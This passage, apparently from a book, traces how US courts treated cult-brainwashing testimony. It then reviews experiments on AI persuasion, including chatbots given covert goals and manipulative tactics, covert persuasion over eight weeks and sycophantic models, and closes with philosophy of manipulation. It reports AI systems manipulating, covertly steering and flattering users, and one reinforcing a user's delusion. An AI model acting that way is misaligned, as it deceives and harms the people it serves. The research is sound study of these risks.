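Most of these papers are public only because people involved in the dispute published them. CESNUR's *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA* is the main collection, and it includes the brief, the memorandum and the last draft of Singer's report. Amitrani and Di Marzio say their article prompted CESNUR to post most of the collection. They belonged to a Catholic group in Rome that studies sects, they published in a journal of the American Family Foundation, and Langone helped them with their research.

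Both sides quote the same words from the memorandum, so there is little reason to doubt the text, but omissions could mislead readers. The version that circulated did not include the two internal reviews, and Grady's review is known from quotations in a court case. Langone also told Amitrani and Di Marzio that during one lawsuit somebody handed him a copy of the memorandum without its last paragraph, apparently lost in photocopying. Amitrani and Di Marzio seem to mean the sentence about insufficient information.

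### Kropinski's verdict overturned

The theory's first serious defeat on appeal came in *Kropinski v. World Plan Executive Council* (1988). Robert Kropinski, who had practised Transcendental Meditation for years, sued the organisation that taught it. Singer told the jury that the movement used a system of thought reform that had changed his whole view of the world without threats or force. He won, but the federal appeals court in Washington, which had written the general acceptance test, unanimously reversed the decision to admit her testimony. The judges held that Kropinski had offered no evidence that her theory had "a significant following in the scientific community, let alone general acceptance".

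The ruling rested on what Kropinski's lawyers had failed to prove. Another litigant could still submit many supporting statements from psychologists, and a defendant in a later case soon did so.

### Molko and the hidden church

The Supreme Court of California was more receptive in October 1988. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, Mosk (1988) wrote for six of the seven justices, who allowed most of the claims against the Unification Church to go to trial. The justices were persuaded mainly by how the church had recruited the two plaintiffs.

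David Molko was 27 and had just passed the Pennsylvania bar examination when two men approached him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. He asked whether they had a "religious connection" and they said no. They gave him dinner and showed him slides of a farm, and he left for it by van that evening. At the farm, a member went with him even to the bathroom, and exercise, lectures and discussions filled the day. He asked again about religion and got the same answer. On his twelfth day, a woman told him that the group was part of the Unification Church. She explained that people who had heard bad things about the church would not listen if they knew. He stayed, gave the church $6,000 and joined.

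Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked her hosts whether they were "Moonies". They said they were not, and admitted the truth 22 days after meeting her at a bus station.

Molko and Leal sued for fraud, which in California has five elements. The table shows how the church responded to each element when it asked for judgment without a trial.

| Element of fraud | The church's response |
|---|---|
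| A false statement, or hiding the truth | Admitted it for the sake of argument |
| Knowing that it was false | Admitted it for the sake of argument |
| Intending the other person to rely on it | Admitted it for the sake of argument |
| The other person justifiably relying on it | Denied it |
| Resulting damage | Did not contest it at this stage |

The church argued that Molko and Leal had not relied on the lie, because both knew the truth before they became formal members. They replied that by then the church's programme had left them unable to refuse. They needed the brainwashing theory only for the element of reliance, to explain why they still became members after learning the truth.

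The lower courts had excluded the statements of Singer and a psychiatrist, Samuel Benson, and ended the case before trial. Mosk disagreed. He noted that respected authorities stood on both sides of the brainwashing question and wrote, "We need not resolve the controversy." The authorities' disagreement was itself a reason for a trial, because a judge should end a case early only when there is no real dispute about the facts.

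The lower courts had excluded Singer's testimony on the grounds that it contradicted what the plaintiffs said and would put religious beliefs on trial. Mosk rejected both grounds, but he did not hold that the testimony passed the general acceptance test. He declined to consider the church's other objections because it had not raised them in the Court of Appeal. He also found the theory "amply stated" in the plaintiffs' own declarations, where Leal described herself as "robot-like", so the case could go forward even if the experts were never allowed to testify.

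Mosk reasoned that religious freedom did not protect the lie. A fraud verdict would leave members free to worship, preach and live together, and would close only "one questionable avenue" of recruitment. It also required no ruling on whether anyone's faith was real. He distinguished the case from *Katz*, in which parents had wanted to remove people who still believed. But he upheld the dismissal of Leal's claim for false imprisonment. She admitted she could have walked out, and said she stayed because she believed her family would go to hell if she left. Mosk held that a threat of divine punishment was protected religious speech.

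Justice Carl Anderson, who dissented on fraud, searched the plaintiffs' testimony for signs that they were still thinking for themselves. Molko had considered leaving the farm and decided to stay. He had threatened to hit a member who followed him around, and he still doubted that Moon was the Messiah. He gave the church $6,000 without mentioning that he had several thousand more. "I drew the line," he testified. Anderson also argued that isolation, strict routine, guilt and the promise of rebirth were as much a part of convent life as of the church's camps, and that no jury could therefore separate brainwashing from conversion without judging the religion.

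Anderson was more convincing about brainwashing than the majority. A man who hides his savings from a group has some independent judgment left. Anderson was less convincing about the deception, because Molko and Leal had asked the one question that mattered to them more than once, and the recruiters had lied. The lie was wrong even if both later chose freely to stay. A court could have limited the harm from the lie to the weeks before they learned the truth, and they would have needed no expert on the human will to prove it. The majority tied the larger claim to brainwashing and left it to a jury, but the parties settled before a jury decided it.

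### What Fishman excluded and what it allowed

The experts got a fuller hearing in Steven Fishman's case. Prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of mail fraud for obtaining money from shareholder lawsuit settlements between 1983 and 1988. He pleaded insanity. Singer was ready to testify that Fishman had been strange and suggestible before he met the Church of Scientology, and that its techniques had then left him living in a delusion. Ofshe would have testified that Fishman was little more than a clerk or fall guy in the church's scheme. The government replied that Fishman had not joined the church until 1986, after most of the crimes.

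Both sides gave Jensen, the federal judge, many statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, and he counted equal numbers for and against the theory. Singer's entry on cults in the *Merck Manual*, a standard medical reference, did not settle the matter either. Jensen therefore turned to the professional associations as "a more significant barometer".

Jensen's account of the American Psychological Association was mostly accurate. He understood that its withdrawal from the brief was procedural. But he dated the rejection of Singer's report to October 1988, 17 months too late, perhaps because that was the month of the *Molko* ruling. He also wrote that the association had found that the report lacked scientific merit and its supporting studies lacked methodological rigor. This wording closely follows Fowler and Bigg's 1989 account, which was harsher than the board's own memorandum.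 Jensen did not mention the board's statement that it lacked the information to take a position.

The American Sociological Association's position was no clearer. It joined a similar brief in *Molko* in May 1989, when the case was before the US Supreme Court, but had withdrawn by August after Ofshe and other members objected. Jensen acknowledged that the association had not formally joined either side.

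None of this changed the result. Fishman had to show that the field generally accepted the theory, and a professional body that thinks it lacks the information to decide has not accepted it. The testimony therefore failed the test even on Amitrani and Di Marzio's reading of the memorandum. Jensen also found no consensus that people lose their free will when nobody uses or threatens force, or on how to measure the loss if they do. That was a better reason for his ruling than the associations' silence.

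In April 1990 Jensen excluded all of Ofshe's testimony. Ofshe was a sociologist with no training in diagnosing patients, and Jensen thought his description of Scientology would prejudice the jury. Jensen allowed Singer to describe her examination of Fishman, repeat what he had told her about his time in Scientology, and give her opinion on whether he had been suffering from a mental defect. She could not use thought reform to explain what had caused any such defect.

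She also had to use the federal definition of insanity, which Congress had narrowed in 1984. Under that definition, a defendant must have been unable to understand what he was doing or that it was wrong, and an inability to control himself is not enough. A theory that brainwashing overpowers the will would therefore have been of limited use to Fishman even if psychologists had generally accepted it.

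Mosk and Jensen considered much the same disagreement among experts but drew opposite conclusions because they were answering different questions. Mosk was deciding whether a judge should end the case without a trial, and he thought the dispute was a reason to hold one. Jensen was deciding whether the experts could testify at trial, and he ruled that they could not because their views were disputed. Both exaggerated what Lifton and Schein had found, and Jensen's account matches Mosk's almost word for word.

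### After Fishman

Other judges followed Jensen. In *Green v. Maharishi Mahesh Yogi* (1991), another Transcendental Meditation case, a federal court in Washington required only that Singer's theory have "substantial" acceptance and still excluded it. Within months, Scientology's lawyers cited that ruling in their *Motion to Exclude Testimony of Margaret Singer* (1991) and also argued that she was too biased to be an expert.

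Singer and Ofshe tried to recover their reputations by suing. They accused both associations and a number of scholars of conspiring to discredit them, which they said had cost them work as expert witnesses. A federal judge in New York dismissed the first suit in 1993. In June 1994 a California judge dismissed the second under a state law that protects people from lawsuits over what they say on public issues. Neither judge had to decide whether the theory was true. In the second complaint, Singer stated that the association had "described" its rejection of her report as a rejection of her theory. Introvigne treats this statement as an important admission, but Singer was objecting to the association's description.

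*Daubert* was decided too late to apply to any of the leading cases. Richardson and Ginsburg knew of no court that had yet applied it to brainwashing testimony, so they applied it themselves. Richardson was not neutral, since he had signed the 1987 brief and had worked for defendants as a consultant and witness.

Critics thought the brainwashing theory did worst on falsifiability. Some of its supporters seemed to treat joining a strange group as sufficient proof of brainwashing, a claim no observation could count against. Other versions make testable predictions. If brainwashing changes people permanently, members should not leave in large numbers, but they do. If it damages their personalities, psychological tests should find the damage, but Richardson and Ginsburg report that such tests mostly found members to be normal. These results count against the strongest claims, but they don't refute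 Zablocki's narrower theory, in which a group works intensively on only some of the members who stay.

An error rate was even harder to establish. To measure how often Singer was wrong, someone would have had to test whether she could distinguish people known to have lost the ability to choose from people known to have kept it. Nobody had such groups, and the only way to identify their members was the judgment of experts like Singer.

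### Counting opinions as a test of truth

It was reasonable for courts to consider how many professionals accepted an expert's claims when deciding whether jurors should hear them. Richardson and Ginsburg recall that cross-examination and opposing witnesses were seldom enough to counter testimony about brainwashing, because juries tended to believe in it whatever the other side's experts said. An expert who claims to measure something her colleagues don't know how to measure can do real harm in front of such a jury.

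Counting expert opinions was a poor test of whether the theory was true, because few of the opinions were independent. The scholars who signed the 1987 brief cited one another's studies in it, and many of the psychologists on the other side had worked with Singer. The associations' positions came from even fewer people. Four reviewers assessed Singer's report, and the directors reversed the decision to join the brief by a narrow vote. Probably few of the association's 60,000 or more members had studied a religious group.

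The answer also depended on which professions counted as the relevant field. Jensen asked about psychologists and sociologists, and hardly anyone in the case objected. If he had asked psychiatrists, he would have found that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual had mentioned brainwashing and thought reform since 1980, as possible causes of dissociation in captives of "terrorists or cultists". The 2013 edition lists recruitment by cults among the examples. The manual would have helped Singer's side in a count of professional opinion, but it would not have shown that a psychiatrist can tell whether a particular recruit was able to refuse.

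General acceptance can also lead courts to admit unreliable testimony. For decades American courts admitted testimony from FBI examiners who matched hairs under a microscope, a technique that forensic scientists accepted. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had made erroneous statements in at least 90 per cent of the trial transcripts it had reviewed by then.

The evidence was a better reason to reject the strong theory than the votes against it were. Most people who went through the church's workshops did not join, and most of those who joined soon left. Singer had mostly interviewed people who had been through deprogramming. A judge could have excluded her testimony on those grounds without asking how many psychologists agreed with her.

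Experts on chatbots will probably face similar limits. A psychiatrist who has examined a user can testify that he was delusional, as Singer could about Fishman. To testify that the chatbot caused the delusion, she will need evidence about how often similar people become delusional without using one. If she testifies that the chatbot took away his power to choose, she will have the same trouble Singer had explaining how she knows.

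Lawyers will also look for professional bodies to quote. In November 2025 the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory about using chatbots for mental health. A professional body can sensibly urge caution before it knows the cause of a problem, so the advisory shouldn't be taken as a finding that chatbots cause delusions.

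## Experiments on persuasion by AI systems

To test whether the Unification Church's methods could override a person's will, researchers would have had to randomly assign half of the willing guests to the full workshop and half to a plain lecture on the same doctrine, then count who joined. Only the church could have run such a trial, and it had no reason to. Testing whether membership made people ill would have been even harder, because membership itself would have had to be randomly assigned. Researchers could only compare people who had chosen whether to be members, so they kept arguing about who had been unhappy before joining.

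Researchers studying a chatbot can assign people to groups at random, so that each group has roughly the same number of lonely or unwell people. They can also change one instruction to the chatbot and keep everything else the same.

Most of these experiments measure the effects of chatbots that were told to change people's minds. This suits fears about propaganda, or about a company that wants to steer its users, but it is a poor test of what happened to Allan Brooks because, as far as anyone knows, nobody told ChatGPT to convince him of his theory. Experiments on flattering replies and on weeks of everyday use come closer to his situation.

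### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test of manipulation specifically. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies this was their support for a proposal. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. They then learned more about the subject in one of three ways, decided by chance:

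- They turned over cards with one-sided arguments, and had no contact with an AI.
- They chatted with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them to one side but also had instructions not to deceive them or invent facts.
- They chatted with Gemini when it had the covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

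Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it (efficacy). A model that often uses clumsy tactics can have high propensity and low efficacy. People who argued that groups brainwashed their members often inferred efficacy from propensity, listing a group's techniques and concluding that they had worked.

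To measure how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, another AI model searched its replies for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had only the covert goal and no such instructions.

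The table shows one measure of efficacy. Of the people who initially opposed the side that the cards or Gemini favored, it gives the share who switched to that side.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini, covert goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more people's opinions than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly in this effect, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. Both had less effect on people's actions than on their opinions. About 40 per cent of people who had talked to either version agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34 per cent of those who had read the cards, and donations did not differ significantly.

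This is good evidence that the extra tactics added little on policy questions, but it doesn't show that manipulation never works. In the health studies, only the version with instructions to manipulate won over more opponents than the cards did. In the finance studies, that version strengthened people's existing preferences more than the other version did. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked their counting method, so nobody knows how the two versions' tactics differed in health and finance, where the instructions mattered.

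The cards also affect the comparison. In the health studies, they took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, while participants found Gemini repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries on 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from American and British volunteers may not apply elsewhere.

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, but these are only correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

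The counts are approximate. The model that searched for tactics agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a deliberately difficult set.

Experiments with simulated users can give very different results about how well manipulation works. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each held 1,000 conversations with an AI model playing the user. Simulated users resisted less when talking to models with higher manipulation scores, with a correlation of about -0.89 between score and resistance. However, versions of GPT-4o played the users and graded the conversations, so the grader may simply have marked users as less resistant wherever it detected manipulation.

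Simulated users can also distort estimates of how often a model manipulates. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, Gemini's two rates of manipulative replies more than doubled, to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent. In the same simulations, the rate was 1.9 per cent when Gemini was told only to help the user reach a decision. That condition is the closest to ordinary use, and its low rate suggests that most of the manipulation in the main studies came from giving the model a side to take.

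### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A chatbot may be better at persuasion than people without having any special hold over the mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, those people discussed a British policy question by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The researchers compared how much their opinions changed with how much opinions changed among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

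| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, points out of 100 | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To give the debaters the best chance, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching that followed, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

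The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to a debater's speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference between persuaders, whether human or AI. An unrestricted model made about 37 claims per conversation, and a slowed one made about 12.

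This explanation is much more ordinary than a loss of will. An AI that wins by making three times as many points is more like a well-briefed lawyer than the witchcraft Hunter described. The AI also had instructions to argue with information, so the experiment didn't measure how well flattery or threats would have worked.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7, compared with an unrelated chat. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, so the AI's threefold advantage is approximate. People also give away pennies from an unexpected bonus more easily than their own savings.

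Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. People who had talked to the fundraising AI were no more generous with a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. The released prisoners Schein and Lifton studied had also drifted back toward their earlier views, though much else in their lives had changed too.

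### Eight weeks of covert argument

A religious group can work on a recruit for weeks or months, and the brainwashing theorists thought this influence worked best when the recruit didn't notice it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of slow, hidden influence. They built their own chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to experimental groups.

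For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

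Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could easily have been due to chance. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which was just distinguishable from zero. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on the same scale.

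The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of its users, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result. The estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did get the covert argument, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings didn't change their views more than the rest. The covert remarks were also short, typically about 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 from the open chatbot.

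The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended but measured the covert effect when many of the remarks were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would drop to about 0.05, not far above the covert effect. The covert effect would presumably fade too. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the open one.

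Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, these users also rated theirs as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this would therefore risk losing customers for very little influence, at least on a single political question.

Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could do more, such as training the model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions. Their participants also kept their jobs, friends and other sources of news, so the experiment did not reproduce the closed surroundings that Ofshe and Singer described. It is still evidence against the idea that a trusted chatbot can change its users' opinions without their noticing, just through daily use.

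### Flattery and advice

A chatbot can also influence people without instructions to persuade them, simply by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They chose posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault 51 per cent of the time.

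The same researchers then ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half had a version that took their side about as often as commercial products do. On seven-point scales, they were afterwards about one point more convinced than the other half that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their version more and were keener to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel, and the effects were larger, at about 2 points and 1.5 points.

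These are large effects for one conversation, but Cheng and colleagues measured them immediately afterward and asked about people's intentions, not their actions. The comparison chatbot was much less willing to take the user's side, so some of the difference may have come from its criticism rather than the other version's flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with that problem by adding a neutral chatbot that gave several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, users of the flattering version blamed the other person in a conflict no more than users of the neutral version did, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. The two teams asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest flattery alone has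 a weaker effect than the earlier experiment implied.

In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The flattering group became more inclined than the neutral group to take such problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

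People who talked to the flattering AI spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and they showed no loss of intellectual humility. The researchers had chosen topics where flattery could do real damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so it is mildly reassuring that they didn't find more harm. But when another 500 people tried all three styles, 55 per cent wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

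### Weeks of companionship and everyday use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people attached to it. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder by fixed amounts, like doses in a drug trial. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people used it only once.

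At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4. Their attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder than people with cold ones when the week's conversations ended. At the end of the trial, they were also about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

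People grew most attached to the moderately warm version, while the warmest one put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was somewhat warmer than their unaltered version but less warm than the moderately warm one. Ordinary chatbots may therefore produce some of this attachment by default.

The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. They found it in 23 per cent of participants, and estimated that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, compared with the cold ones. "Dependency" seems too strong a word for this. The study measured wanting with a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. The increase came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and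 people often feel sad when an experience ends even if they weren't dependent on it.

The four-week study by Fang and colleagues is the trial nearest to everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text (ordinary ChatGPT) or one of two voices, and also randomized whether they chose their own topics. Participants largely chose how long they talked. At the end, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, by at most 0.11 on a five-point scale. That result depends on adjusting for time spent, which the voices increased, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

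Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people, but the season could explain both. OpenAI's report *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) covers the same trial, so it does not count as a second confirmation.

### Rare reactions, heavy use and vulnerable people

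None of these experiments was big enough to detect an increase in psychosis. At the usual yearly rate of new cases, the expected number among the 2,028 people in the four-week companionship trial would be 0.04. Even a tenfold increase in risk would have raised that to less than half a case. The absence of breakdowns in trials like these is therefore no evidence that chatbots don't cause them.

Participants in the experiments also had far less exposure to AI than people in the worst reported cases. Those in the ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day, or two and a half hours over the month. The heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day, or about 13 hours in total. Brooks spent 300 hours in three weeks. The longest experiment exposed people to covert argument for only eight weeks. Nobody knows whether small changes in attachment or social satisfaction would level off over a year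 or keep growing.

Ethics limits what these experiments can test. No review board should let researchers assign someone with a history of psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions. Akbulut and colleagues ruled out causing real harm and used invented funds and supplements, and Cheng and colleagues steered people towards low-stakes quarrels. These were the right decisions, but they mean the experiments mostly show how fairly healthy volunteers respond to mild versions of the problem.

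Researchers could ethically run the opposite experiment. They could give a less flattering version of a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its heavy users, then check whether they sleep better or see more of their friends than the other half. This would expose nobody to a new danger. If vulnerable users did better with the less flattering version, that would be strong evidence that the usual one had been doing some harm.

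### Changed minds and good reasons

A shift on an opinion scale looks the same whether someone has learned something or been tricked. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", because people who changed their minds had usually read both sound and manipulative arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Someone who changes her mind after reading 37 claims in 14 minutes may be better informed, or she may have given in to assertions she had no time to check.

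Researchers could partly separate these possibilities by later giving participants a list of the chatbot's false claims and the important facts it left out. People who changed their minds for good reasons should mostly keep their new opinion, and those who relied on the false claims should tend to move back. The test would be less useful for flattery, because a chatbot can tell someone he was right to be angry without making any claim that a fact-checker could look up.

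## Manipulation without a manipulator's intent

The researchers who ran the persuasion experiments wrote their chatbots' instructions, but nobody seems to have wanted ChatGPT to convince Allan Brooks of his theory. A defender of ChatGPT could therefore argue as follows:

- Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them.
- Chatbots have no intentions.
- Therefore, chatbots cannot manipulate anyone.

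The argument is valid, but even if ChatGPT can't manipulate people, it may still be the reason Brooks held his belief, and OpenAI may still be to blame for how it trained the model.

In the Unification Church cases, recruiters meant to win converts and hid the church's name to do it, which proved deception but not that anyone had lost the power to choose. A chatbot's log, by contrast, can show that it reinforced a user's delusion for weeks, with no sign that anyone intended it to. Investigators then need evidence other than a plan to find out where that influence came from.

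### Whether manipulation requires intent

An influential definition of online manipulation supports the premise. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion leaves only one sensible option, but both work openly. Under this definition, a psychiatrist who advertises on a health website is not manipulating anyone, but he would be if he showed the advertisement only to people he suspects are depressed, at the hours when they feel worst.

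Requiring intent excludes accidental influence from the definition of manipulation. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, the philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues describe a case in which someone accidentally triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive an old relationship. The desire bypasses Daniel's judgment, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

A person can manipulate others without thinking of it as manipulation. A mother who has always got her way by sighing may believe that she is only expressing her feelings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator aim at some result and be reckless about how she gets it.

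In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2022) separates what a manipulator does from what happens to the victim. Shakespeare's Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Klenk argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would still be wrong with it if Iago turned out to be a machine. On this view, Othello's behavior counts as manipulated because an injustice explains it. To apply this view to Brooks, we would have to say what OpenAI owed him. One possibility is an honest answer when he kept asking whether his discovery was real.

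One can also accept the premise without excusing the technology. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, agrees that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that many cases of algorithmic influence lack. He concludes that critics of such influence need a different concept.

### Whether chatbots have intentions

Nobody has shown that a chatbot has intentions in the sense of conscious purposes. Carroll and colleagues use a weaker definition that involves no claim about a machine's inner life. A system intends a behavior, in their sense, if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective.

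Henry Ashton proposed four conditions for saying that a system intends a result: it has alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. A flattering chatbot clearly meets the first condition, since it could have disagreed. It can observe the user's next message, but usually not a rating. Whether it foresees the user's reaction is hard to establish without examining its internal workings, and the result benefits it only in the sense that training rewarded similar replies.

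A chatbot instructed to sell something comes closer to having intent. It has an objective and can detect whether the customer agrees to buy. In this weaker sense, the premise that chatbots have no intentions is doubtful for at least some of them.

Investigators can also look for intent outside the chatbot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing it based on the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or foreseeable effects. But foreseeable effects are better evidence of negligence than of intent, and the paper acknowledges that this test resembles one for negligence. A company can foresee that some customers will grow too attached to its product without wanting them to.

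### Four accounts of manipulation

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Good arguments and armed robbery can do that too, so he distinguishes manipulation as an attempt to put someone in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to its cause. The state must be faulty by the manipulator's own standards, so someone who frightens you about a danger he believes in is not manipulating you, even if he is wrong.

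Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, sets two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk's definition allows manipulation to be open. In an example he borrows, an employee tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will miss a promotion. He makes no secret of his intentions, and it works anyway. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, an influence would stop being manipulation once the victim noticed it. Susser and colleagues reply to cases like this that the manipulator has usually tried to hide his strategy and failed, but the employee in this example doesn't try to hide his.

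The definition still requires an aim. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces the aim with a function, so that influence can count as manipulation if its effect on people explains why it exists. A video recommender that picks whatever keeps people watching would qualify, because it does not pick videos in order to show viewers a reason to watch.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They describe four aspects on which definitions differ:

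- **Incentives:** whether influencing people increases the reward a system receives in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect an objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way it is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one version, whether they would have been better off without its action.

They see problems with including intent in a definition of manipulation, because nobody agrees on how to measure it, and with leaving it out. A definition without intent seems too lax, because it would cover a system that was trying out random replies during training and once did something covert, harmful and well rewarded.

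The table applies the four accounts to four cases. The slot machine's makers designed it to produce near misses, in which two symbols match and the third stops just short. The recruiter sincerely believes in his group and showers newcomers with affection because older members taught him to. Nobody wanted the sycophantic chatbot to flatter users. The sales chatbot's owner told it only to sell a product.

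| | Slot machine | Sincere recruiter | Sycophantic chatbot | Chatbot told to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes, by its makers, if players don't realise how near misses affect them | No, because he isn't trying to hide anything or exploit a weakness | No, because nobody intended it | Only if the owner intended hidden pressure |
| Noggle | Yes, by its makers, if they want players to overrate their chances | No, because he thinks the beliefs he spreads are true | No, though users may end up with faulty beliefs | Yes, if the owner wants buyers to overrate the product |
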